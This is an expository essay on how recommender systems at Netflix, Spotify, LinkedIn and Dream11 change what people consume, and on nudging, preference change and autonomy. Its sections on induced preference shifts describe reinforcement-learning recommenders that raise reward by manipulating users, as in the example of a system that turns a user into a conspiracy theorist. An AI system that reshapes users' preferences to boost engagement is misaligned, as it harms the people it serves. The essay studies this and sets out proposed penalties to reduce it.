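Recommendations account for a far larger share of activity in Netflix's figures than in Amazon's click counts. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) attribute about 80 per cent of the 97 billion hours people watched in the first half of 2026 to recommendations, a percentage they take from *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). Like the clicks on Amazon, the hours attributed to recommendations include programmes that viewers would have found for themselves.

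Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the effect of recommendations from what viewers already wanted. They used records of about 2 million American subscribers over five weeks in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available. (Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.)

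In their model, a user watches one title a day or nothing. Each title *j* has a value *v*ⱼ for the user, which is the sum of her taste for it, inferred from what she has watched before, and a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently the homepage displays it. The chance that she watches title *j* is then

P(*j*) = exp(*v*ⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ)),

where the sum covers every title and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

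Netflix varies its recommendations partly at random to learn from the response, and the researchers used this variation to estimate the bonuses. They assumed that when two users look the same in the system's data but see different recommendations, the difference is as good as random. Economists normally learn about demand from changes in price, but subscribers pay nothing extra for a film. As Aridor explains in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, changing which titles people see provides similar information.

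For each title, Zielnicki and colleagues then compared targeted users who see it recommended with average users who don't. *Ȳ*(1) and *Ȳ*(0) are the average chances that users in general watch the title with and without a recommendation, and *Ȳ*ᵀ(1) and *Ȳ*ᵀ(0) are the same averages for the users the system targeted. The gap between the groups, *Ȳ*ᵀ(1) − *Ȳ*(0), is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Formula | Share of the gap | Example, per 10,000 users |
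|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | *Ȳ*ᵀ(0) − *Ȳ*(0) | 51.3% | 161 − 10 = 151 |
| Exposure | *Ȳ*(1) − *Ȳ*(0) | 6.8% | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Targeting | [*Ȳ*ᵀ(1) − *Ȳ*ᵀ(0)] − [*Ȳ*(1) − *Ȳ*(0)] | 41.9% | (304 − 161) − 20 = 123 |

Selection arises because targeted users were already more likely to watch the title. Exposure is the effect a recommendation would have on an average user, and targeting is the additional effect it has on the people the system picked. The figures in the last column are invented to fit the estimated shares and the study's estimate that a recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching.

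In the example, 304 of every 10,000 targeted users watch the title when Netflix recommends it, and 161 would have watched it without the recommendation. So slightly more than half of this viewing would have happened anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues add selection and targeting together and attribute 93 per cent of the gap to the system's ability to identify the right users. That figure is a reasonable measure of how well the system finds an audience, but it includes selection, which the recommendation does not cause. Among targeted users, the recommendation causes the exposure and targeting parts, which together make up 48.7 per cent of the gap.

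The large share for targeting also depends on the form of the model, which gives every user the same bonus for a given title and position. When the chance of watching is small, a fixed bonus multiplies it by roughly the same factor for everyone, so the model automatically assigns larger percentage-point gains to users who start with a higher chance. This is close to the proportional assumption that Sato and colleagues question. A fan who will look for the new season whatever the homepage shows may not respond to a recommendation at all, but the model will predict a large response unless her chance of watching is already very high.

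The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more of one category of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. They measured where viewing went when titles became less prominent, including how much of it disappeared. The results had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the model predicts how viewers switch between titles, but weaker evidence about which users respond most, because the comparison used totals for each title.

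### What worse recommendations would cost Netflix

The model can also estimate how much people would watch if Netflix used a different algorithm. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles. It rises as fewer titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
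|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everybody | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, represents each user and title as a short list of numbers learned from past viewing. The estimates imply that this older method would already achieve most of the newer system's gain in engagement over random recommendations. The newer system adds a smaller gain and spreads viewing over many more titles.

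None of these comparisons removes recommendations. Even in the random case, the homepage displays as many titles as before, and users can still search or continue a series. The model predicts that in that case they would watch on 84 per cent as many days as they do now. This suggests that people would not lose most of their viewing without good recommendations, even though most of it starts from a recommendation.

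Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, because the model assumes that people would trust a random homepage as much as the present one. But the losses could also be smaller. Users who found the homepage useless might search more, as Sharma and colleagues expected of Amazon's customers. The comparison also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may have made the older technology look worse than it was.

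The researchers decline to say how much users benefit. They expect that a service people keep paying for probably does them some good, but the bonus in their model could represent several things. A viewer might learn from a recommendation that she would enjoy a film, or the recommendation might simply draw her attention to it. Either could increase viewing by the same amount but affect her welfare differently.

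### Withholding recommendations at Spotify

Spotify had more direct evidence of what people do without a recommendation because it already ran a holdback experiment, in which a company withholds a recommendation or an update from a random group of users. Vlontzos and colleagues used the data to train a model that predicts, for each listener and item, the chance that the listener streams the item after seeing it recommended (*p*₁) and the chance that they stream it if Spotify withholds the recommendation (*p*₀).

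Spotify measures *p*₁ and *p*₀ over different periods, so the difference between them isn't the effect of the recommendation. After making a recommendation, Spotify counts only streams that follow within minutes or hours. When it withholds the recommendation, it counts any stream in the next two days, since people take longer to find things by themselves. Suppose a listener is going to play a new album tomorrow evening whatever happens. If she sees the recommendation this morning and ignores it, Spotify won't count tomorrow's stream, though it would have if it had withheld the recommendation. Subtracting *p*₀ from *p*₁ would then make it look as if the recommendation had put her off.

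Vlontzos and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each prediction. Spotify shows the recommendation only if

*p*₁ ≥ *θ*₁ and *p*₀ ≤ *θ*₀.

The first condition is that the listener is likely to respond, and the second is that she is unlikely to find the item herself. Suppose *θ*₁ is 20 per cent and *θ*₀ is 30 per cent.

| Listener | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Does Spotify recommend the album? |
|---|---|---|---|
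| Checks the artist's page every week | 90% | 85% | No |
| Would like the artist but has never heard of her | 25% | 2% | Yes |
| Dislikes this kind of music | 1% | 0% | No |
| Likes the artist but often misses new releases | 80% | 35% | No |

The rule works as intended for the first three listeners. The fourth might well have benefited from a reminder, but she doesn't get one because her chance of finding the album is just above the threshold. A rule based on the size of the effect could have included her, if Spotify had measured both outcomes over the same period.

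The researchers tested the rule for two weeks on millions of users. Two groups received recommendations from the same new model, but Spotify applied only the first threshold to one group and both thresholds to the other. Adding the second threshold reduced the number of times Spotify displayed a recommendation by 7.1 per cent. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.86 per cent to a rise of 0.21 per cent.

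If people had listened to this content only because of recommendations, and the withheld recommendations had been as effective as the rest, listening would have fallen by about 7 per cent. The largest fall within the confidence interval is about an eighth of that. The test is therefore good evidence that the rule identified recommendations that made little difference.

Because the rule removed 7 per cent of impressions, Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93 per cent were already incremental, meaning that users would not have discovered the content without them. But the 7 per cent figure depends on thresholds they chose to meet targets for reducing impressions, subject to limits on how much listening could fall. The same reasoning would have put the incremental share at 97 per cent with a target of 3 per cent and, if listening had held up, at 85 per cent with a target of 15 per cent.

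Some of the remaining impressions must also have changed nothing. With the thresholds in the table, Spotify would still recommend an album to listeners who had a 25 per cent chance of finding it themselves, and a quarter of them would have played it anyway. Many other people presumably ignore the recommendations they see, and the calculation counts those impressions as incremental even though they have no effect on listening. The test shows that Spotify could drop 7 per cent of impressions with little loss, but it does not show how many of the others caused anyone to listen.

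### Withholding updates at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues report a different kind of holdback experiment, in which everyone still received personalised recommendations but some people did not receive improvements to them. It involved 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the algorithm as it stood at the start, while the other received each update as Netflix released it. The updates included new ranking models and changes in how much weight the system gave to actions such as playing a title or giving it a thumbs-up.

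| Outcome | Difference for subscribers who got the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.37 per cent is about 13 seconds a day. Across the 97 billion hours viewed on Netflix in the first half of 2026, it would be about 360 million hours.

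The updates moved recommendations away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles and toward moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted the same way. Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a hit is the safest recommendation when a system has little information about a person's tastes. A better algorithm gets more information from the same viewing records, so it can identify people who would prefer something less famous. Very obscure titles gained little, perhaps because too few people had watched them for the system to predict who else might like them. Zielnicki and colleagues similarly estimated that targeting benefits moderately popular titles most.

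The experiment also provides some evidence about whether people liked what they watched. Subscribers with the updates watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least half an hour and gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings. But they also started more titles, and the proportions they watched for at least half an hour or rated positively fell slightly. The proportions they watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes didn't change detectably.

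Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations had two opposite effects on how well titles suited people on average. Some people switched from a hit to something that suited them better, which should raise the average. Others watched something when they would otherwise have watched nothing, and these extra titles may have appealed to them less. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the people who switched enjoyed their choices more. Overall, people found more titles they liked, but a typical title suited them no better than before.

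### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from these results that Spotify's recommendations do far more than Amazon's, because the percentages answer different questions.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Product page with and without its recommendation links | Clicks on those links | About 25% causal |
| Zielnicki and colleagues, on single titles | Title with and without a recommendation | Chance that targeted users watch that title | Recommendation causes 48.7% of their gap over average users |
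| Zielnicki and colleagues, on algorithms | Current system and three simpler ones | Chance of watching anything that day | 4 to 16% lower with the simpler ones |
| Vlontzos and colleagues | One threshold and two | Listening to recommended content | No significant change with 7.1% fewer impressions |
| Aridor and colleagues | Two months of updates and none | Hours watched | +0.37% |

Suppose Netflix recommends a thriller to Ana and she watches it. Without the recommendation, she would have watched a comedy of the same length. The recommendation caused her to watch the thriller but had no effect on her total viewing time. If last year's algorithm would also have recommended the thriller, the updates since then did not change what she watched. All three results are correct, but none is the one true measure of the recommender's effect, because each uses a different outcome or comparison.

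The size of an effect also depends on how good the alternative is. Two months of updates increased the number of days on which people played something by 0.21 per cent, about a twentieth of the 4 per cent that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to roughly ten years of progress. The 0.21 per cent measures a small change to a system that was already very good, not the effect of having recommendations at all.

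Even within Netflix, "incremental" has more than one meaning. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, use it for the value that would be lost if the company removed an item and the recommender put its next-best choice in the gap. They calculate this for an item *i* as

Incrementality(*i*) = Irreplaceability(*i*) × Universality(*i*).

Universality is the probability that the item is eligible to be recommended, and irreplaceability is how much it adds when it is eligible. Guo and colleagues checked their estimates for rows of titles on the homepage against 11 trials in which Netflix removed rows, and the estimates accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in the losses. By this measure, a film that millions of people enjoy could have almost no incremental value if the system could offer them another they would watch just as readily. The measure is useful for deciding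 which rows to keep, but it wouldn't show whether Ana needed the recommendation.

### Added consumption and added benefit

All these studies measure changes in behaviour. The earlier formula for the benefit of a nudge was *τb* − *c*. Holdback experiments are a very good way to estimate *τ*, the change in the chance that a person picks the option, but they don't estimate *b*, how much better off the option makes her. Engagement is a poor guide to whether an extra hour of television was the best part of someone's day or an hour of lost sleep.

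A recommendation with a small *τ* can still be useful to the person who gets it. If three-quarters of the clicks that Sharma and colleagues studied were convenience clicks, the links saved a great many searches, a benefit that an incremental recommender's objective leaves out.

Companies have good reasons to care more about changing people's choices than about saving them effort. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of marketing on LinkedIn. The existing system targeted the members most likely to respond. The new one targeted those whose behaviour the marketing was expected to change most, and could leave a member alone if it predicted no gain from contacting her. The company's measure of long-term value rose by 7.2 per cent, although the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.1 per cent. Members who would have bought anyway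 may like seeing fewer advertisements. But the system maximises value to LinkedIn, so it would target a member who could be persuaded to buy something she didn't need ahead of one who had already decided to buy something useful.

The conflict is clearer when the extra consumption is extra spending. In early 2025, users of Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, paid to enter contests for cash prizes. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusted the size of the contests offered to each user. The system learned which adjustments most improved a weighted total of short-term engagement, an indicator of long-term retention, and revenue, all measured against the standard contests. Revenue, the total users paid to enter, had twice the weight of either of the others.

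Revenue rose by 0.42 per cent in a trial with 6 million users, and the gain was 0.51 per cent after Dream11 extended the system to everybody. The number of people using the app each day didn't change significantly, so about the same number of people were staking more money. Some may have found contests they enjoyed more, while others may have spent more than they meant to. Both groups counted equally for the system if their entry fees rose by the same amount. Helping a user to find slightly faster the contest he was already going to enter added no revenue.

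## When steering changes the preferences it learns

Hypernudging systems infer what people want from how they behave, but they may also change what people want. A preference shift is a change in someone's preferences caused by the system that is learning them. Such shifts can make a system look accurate even when it has not detected any preference that people already had.

### Predictions that come true

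Suppose a music service places each listener on a scale from 0 (only familiar songs) to 100 (only new ones). One listener's preference starts at 40. The service always recommends a mix at 60, and each round of listening closes a fifth of the gap between her preference and the mix. After *n* rounds her preference is

*p*ₙ = 60 − 20 × 0.8ⁿ,

which is about 53 after five rounds and about 58 after ten. The prediction error, meaning the distance between the mix and what she wants, falls from 20 to about 2. The service has learned nothing about her, since it would have gone on recommending 60 to anybody.

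A service that did learn could produce exactly the same errors. Its recommendation might start at 60 and move a fifth of the way toward her each round, while she stays at 40. Or she and the recommendation might each move a tenth of the way toward the other per round.

| Who moves | Recommendation after ten rounds | Her preference after ten rounds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the listener | 60 | 57.9 | 2.1 |
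| Only the service | 42.1 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Both, equally | 51.1 | 48.9 | 2.1 |

Tracking her preference separately from the recommendation would show that her preference changed in the first case, but not why. She might have been tiring of familiar songs anyway, in which case the service correctly predicted the change. A holdback experiment could settle this. If similar listeners who don't receive the mix stay at 40, the mix caused the change. Her delight in the new music would still be weak evidence that the change was good for her, since the recommendations helped produce that delight.

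### Asking the earlier self, the later self or both

Some changes of preference seem clearly welcome. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings persuade him to stop. Afterwards he is glad he stopped and cannot imagine why anyone would do it. But Sunstein admits that people's approval is less reassuring when a choice architect has altered the preferences behind it, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

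Pettigrew asks when a government may nudge people into choices that will change their values. In his main example, a person deciding whether to adopt a child is inclined to remain child-free. She values having time for friends and volunteering, and money for other projects. She also knows from talking to parents that she would probably bond so strongly with an adopted child that she would come to prefer life as a parent. The government then nudges her to adopt, and her values change as expected.

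If we consult her later self, the nudge passes the "as judged by themselves" test. Yet the government has steered her toward an end she didn't have, knowing she would acquire it as a result. Pettigrew adds that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might pass, because she might now value the child so much that she is glad they were used.

He adapts another case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

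Consulting the *earlier self* gives the right answer for Deborah and protects the person who wants to remain child-free. But it also seems to rule out Jonathan's warnings, and a system that always deferred to our earlier selves would never help us outgrow anything. We could reply that the earlier Jonathan would have agreed to the warnings if he had understood the danger. This works when someone lacks ordinary information, but it is less convincing for adoption, where the experience itself changes what the person values.

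Requiring both selves to approve also blocks the nudge to adopt. But Pettigrew describes a second person for whom this rule fails. He uses the numbers below to illustrate how much she values each life at different times.

| When she judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After remaining child-free | 120 | 128 |

She slightly prefers parenthood before adopting and still prefers it afterward, so both her earlier and later selves approve of the nudge. But adopting would leave her with a life she values at only 12, when she could have had one she valued at 120, with a slight regret.

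Pettigrew proposes weighting and adding up the values of every self affected by a choice. If her present self counts for three-quarters and her future self for a quarter, life as a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, while remaining child-free scores 120. A nudge is legitimate only if the weighted scores favour it both before and after, so this one is not legitimate.

The same method gives a surprising answer in the first case. Pettigrew supposes that the person who is inclined to remain child-free values that life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free. The method therefore makes the nudge legitimate, although this nudge originally seemed to show what was wrong with consulting the later self. With these numbers, the nudge would be illegitimate only if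 she gave her future self less than a thirtieth of the weight.

Pettigrew accepts this result, but it exposes a weakness in the method when the nudger can influence how strongly people feel. A company could make its customers so enthusiastic about a product that their enthusiasm outweighs much of their earlier reluctance. His account offers some protection, since people may give little weight to a future self they find alien, and none to one whose values they find abhorrent. He also requires the nudger to know what weights a person uses, or to have strong evidence of how she would set them, and he expects this knowledge to be hard to get. Without that evidence, he thinks, a government that shapes people's ends abuses its power, much as it would by putting party political propaganda in schools. He suggests that the objection may also apply to others with great power over people's lives, which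 could include a large platform.

### Transformative experiences

Becoming a parent is a standard example of what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes them personally, for example by altering their core preferences. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had their particular child.

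The first part of the definition makes it harder to consult a person's earlier self. The usual remedy for ignorance is to ask what she would choose with full information, but nobody can give her the relevant information before the experience. The second part makes it harder to rely on her later self, because the experience has changed the standard by which she judges.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test has no unique answer for such decisions, since people might be happy whichever way they choose. This extends the problem of Mary, who liked whichever health plan her employer gave her. Mary had no firm preference at first, whereas someone facing a transformative choice may have a definite one that the experience will replace. Paul and Sunstein think comparing people's welfare directly might settle some cases, despite serious doubts about whether such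 different lives can be measured on a common scale. Pettigrew's calculation needs such a scale, since it adds the value a person assigns to parenthood before adopting (8) to the value she assigns to it later (128).

Feeds and recommendations seldom transform anyone in one step, but a person may accept each small change and still object to the total. In the music example, the listener's preference moves by 4 points in the first round and by less in every later one. Suppose she would accept any change of up to 5 points from her current preference, but when it was at 40 she would have refused a move to 58. If we ask her before and after each round, she approves every time. If we ask her at the start about all ten rounds together, she objects. Her approval depends on the period we ask about, so a system that updates daily could pass a daily test forever.

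Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest also asking what people think of the process that changes their preferences. They call wishes about how one's preferences form "preference-change preferences". Jonathan could accept accurate warnings as a way of changing his mind, and most people would reject subliminal messages even if they liked the result. Preferences about the process explain our different reactions to the two cases better than choosing between earlier and later selves does. A feed is harder to judge because it can change a user's taste just by showing more of one thing and less of another, without giving a reason or hiding a message.

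### Why changing users can pay

A recommender can score better by changing people's preferences, even if nobody designed it to change them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen with reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. If the reward is total engagement over many visits, the system may do best by moving users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. These might be tastes for which it has more content, or strong tastes that lead to more clicks than mild ones.

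Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so the first one counts as −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total after *n* rounds of conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100(*n* − 1).

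Bob's total satisfaction is negative after one round, zero after two, and positive from the third onward. A system that plans three rounds ahead and adds up his satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. His later satisfaction counts as a success in this total, although he originally wanted never to see such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Planning only one round ahead would protect Bob in this example, but it doesn't work in every case. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust the recommendations later, so a system that plans one round ahead will favour it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for this reason.

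### Estimating and penalising the shift

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way for companies to estimate preference shifts before releasing a new recommender. Using records of what its existing systems showed users and what those users chose, a company would train a model to infer a user's preferences and predict her next choice. The company could then simulate the new recommender by letting it select items, having the model choose among them, adding the choice to the record, and repeating. Running many such simulations would show how the recommender was likely to change people's preferences.

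To decide which shifts to worry about, the researchers compared the user's new preferences with her original ones and with those she would have developed with random recommendations, which they used as a rough substitute for having no recommender. For each item the user picked, they calculated how much she would have valued it under each set of preferences.

They then trained recommenders to maximise the sum of three equally weighted scores: the value of the items under her present preferences, under her original ones, and under those she would have had with random recommendations. In the music example, a song that suits the listener at 58 would score lower if she would not have liked it at 40.

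| Simulated recommender | Value by present preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans long-term, with the extra scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term system had the highest engagement, but its selections were worth nothing to users by their original standards. The penalised system did far better by those standards, but its engagement was nearly 30 per cent lower. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company would certainly notice it.

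Those recommenders were trained on the simulated users' true behaviour, which no company could know. When the researchers trained recommenders on their estimated model instead, the penalty still raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised system's total as 7.17 rather than 3.36. Its estimates ranked the two systems correctly but would have given the company a false idea of how much the worse one was changing people.

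All the users in these tests were simulated. The researchers made them drift toward preferences that were easier to satisfy, and made some preferences more predictable so that a recommender would do better by moving users toward them. The tests show that the method can detect and reduce harmful shifts when the recommender is rewarded for causing them, but not that real platforms cause such shifts. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often this happens.

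The choice of reference points is also debatable. Even a random feed influences people, and penalising every departure from a person's original tastes would also penalise the changes a good music teacher brings about. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

### Which preferences should the system serve?

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues put Pettigrew's question into mathematical form. In an ordinary reinforcement learning model, a fixed function assigns a value to each outcome. Carroll and colleagues let that function depend on *θ*, the person's current state of mind, and let the system's actions change *θ* as well as the world. A designer must then choose which *θ* to use when adding up the value of outcomes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice, including these six.

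| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist for the sake of his later satisfaction |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the final person approves |
| The person as he would have become without the system | The system may not help him to do better than that, and can still cause unwanted changes |
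| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system favours clickbait |
| Every person he could become | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Serving a person's initial preferences can lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, although being one won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate, and will keep pushing him toward poetry once he is living it.

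Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table. It permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every preference he could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that cannot be made better by some of those preferences without becoming worse by others. The rule would allow a tutor whose help a student would welcome whatever preferences he came to have, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

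Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this caution makes the proposed rule unworkable, because the tools people use always change their preferences. They would let a system improve people's well-being within limits on how much it may shift their preferences or beliefs. One limit caps the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps the dissatisfaction she would feel on looking back from her final state. The second has the familiar problem that the system may have shaped the person who looks back, so the proposal depends heavily on the limits on how far the system may move her. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch but no experiment, and somebody would still have to choose the limits.

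In other recent models, users can resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their innate preferences. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) finds that such users can be better off than passive ones even though they consume less. In the music example, the listener could limit the change in her taste by skipping every second mix. If each skip moves her preference a fifth of the way back toward 40, it settles between about 49 and 51 instead of approaching 60. But she has to notice that her taste is changing, and she misses half the music.

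*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from individual users to whole populations whose values drift. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) recommends that a system respond to unstable moral judgements according to their cause. If someone's view has changed for good reasons, such as further thought, the system should give more weight to her recent answers, but if her answers vary at random, it should try not to follow each variation. A system that cannot tell these cases apart may mistake a passing mood for a lasting change of view, and then help to make the change last by steering her toward it.

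### Evidence from people

Experiments have measured changes in people's ratings, moods, attitudes and stated choices, but not all of these are changes in what people want. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2013 study of anchoring by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues as evidence that recommenders can affect preferences. Anchoring is the tendency of people's answers to drift toward a number they have just seen. A viewer who gives a film four stars after seeing that the system predicted four may have enjoyed it more, or may just have had the number in mind.

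The largest experiment that Kanwal and Tran review altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This is evidence that Facebook as a whole affects political attitudes, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of its ranking system from that of friends' posts or the time Facebook takes up. Kanwal and Tran also report that choosing something can make people like it more, most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A recommender may therefore have the most influence on people who don't yet know what they want, who also have the fewest settled preferences for it to learn.

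AI systems that answer questions or hold conversations could change people more directly. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which such summaries influenced what people thought. But people's attitudes can change because they have learned a relevant fact, without any change in what they value.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether contact with an AI changes whom people want to confide in. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Afterwards,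 the 944 participants included in the final analysis said whom they would choose next time.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | about 68% | 70.1% |
| Person (415 people) | about 62% | 45.5% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the difference of almost 25 percentage points in the last column, which is good evidence of an effect because participants were randomly assigned. They conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But according to the middle column, which is calculated from the sizes of their subgroups, the share choosing AI hardly rose among those who talked to one and fell by about 17 points among those who talked to a person. The experiment is therefore at least as good evidence that talking to a stranger makes people more willing to talk to strangers. We can't say exactly how much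 each partner changed people's minds, because the two questions differed slightly and nobody was assigned to have no conversation.

Much of this change may have been learning. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, and those who talked to a person found strangers less judgmental than they had feared. Someone who wants a sympathetic listener and finds a better one has changed her choice but not her aim. Only participants who had chosen the AI rated it clearly better than a human partner, although its replies to them were no more empathetic than its replies to those who had wanted a person.

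A longer trial, conducted with OpenAI, addressed the concern that one short conversation has only a passing effect. It randomly assigned 981 participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. By the end, people's preferences for discussing personal matters had shifted toward AI and away from humans, but only where the conversations had turned personal. The lack of a shift with impersonal topics suggests that daily chatbot use isn't enough by itself to cause one. However, the trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use ChatGPT.

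Neither experiment tested a system that had learned to steer people toward AI. Participants met a new kind of conversation partner, and a fixed program might have had the same effect. To find out whether adaptation adds to the effect, researchers would have to compare a system that adjusts to each person with one that doesn't, and measure what people want some time after both have stopped.

Lasting changes in behaviour are not sufficient evidence either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment in which an online platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence, including changes in the categories of content in people's feeds, suggests this was largely because the recommender had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and kept showing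 them different content. Someone who saw only the clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes. One way to check would be to give both groups the same feed for a while, from a recommender that used no data from the campaign. Any remaining difference would have to come from the users.

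## Autonomy when a nudge fits the person's wishes

Many objections to personalised steering assume that the system has misread or changed what a person wants. If it has done neither, and leads her exactly where her own considered choice would have led, whether it can still wrong her depends on what autonomy requires. Three cases help to distinguish the possible answers.

Omar enters his sister's address in a navigation app and follows the directions. They take him along the route he would have picked if he had known about the traffic.

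*The hidden feed.* Lena opens a video app that ranks thousands of clips by guessing her tastes. The company doesn't tell her this, and the app looks like a plain list of new clips. The guesses are correct, so the top clips are the ones she would have picked if she'd had time to look through them all.

In one hypothetical case, Carl has wanted a particular guitar for a year. He can afford it and means to buy it eventually. A shop's software has worked out from his browsing when he tends to be tired and lonely. It sends him a fair offer at midnight on one of those days because he is most likely to accept then. He buys the guitar and never regrets it.

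### Endorsing one's own motives

In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt argued that free will depends on whether people are moved by the desires they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict who takes a drug acts on a desire he would rather not act on. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

Omar passes this test easily. Lena watches the clips because she enjoys them, and she is content to act on that enjoyment. Carl is harder to judge because he wanted the guitar but at midnight also wanted to feel less lonely, and either desire could have moved him. If it was loneliness, he may not endorse that motive, even though he is glad to own the guitar.

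Frankfurt's account leaves out how a person came to have her desires. Dworkin added that her reflection must not result from manipulation or deception. The philosopher John Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from a desire if she knew where it came from. Lena probably wouldn't. People who learn that supermarkets arrange their shelves to increase sales usually still want what they bought. She might be angry with the company for hiding the ranking, but her liking for the clips would still be her own.

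### Responding to reasons

Another account is based on how a decision would have gone if the facts had been different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed it as a theory of moral responsibility. When the theory is applied to autonomy, a choice is a person's own if the way she reached it was sensitive to reasons for and against it.

If the road ahead were flooded, Omar would see the water and stop, whatever the app told him. Lena would skip a clip that bored her. She can't respond to clips she never sees, but in this example none of those would have suited her better than the ones she sees.

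Carl's decision is much less sensitive to reasons at midnight than it would have been in the afternoon. Suppose his chances of buying are as follows.

| When the offer arrives | Chance he buys at a fair price | Chance he buys at $200 too much | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Midnight | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

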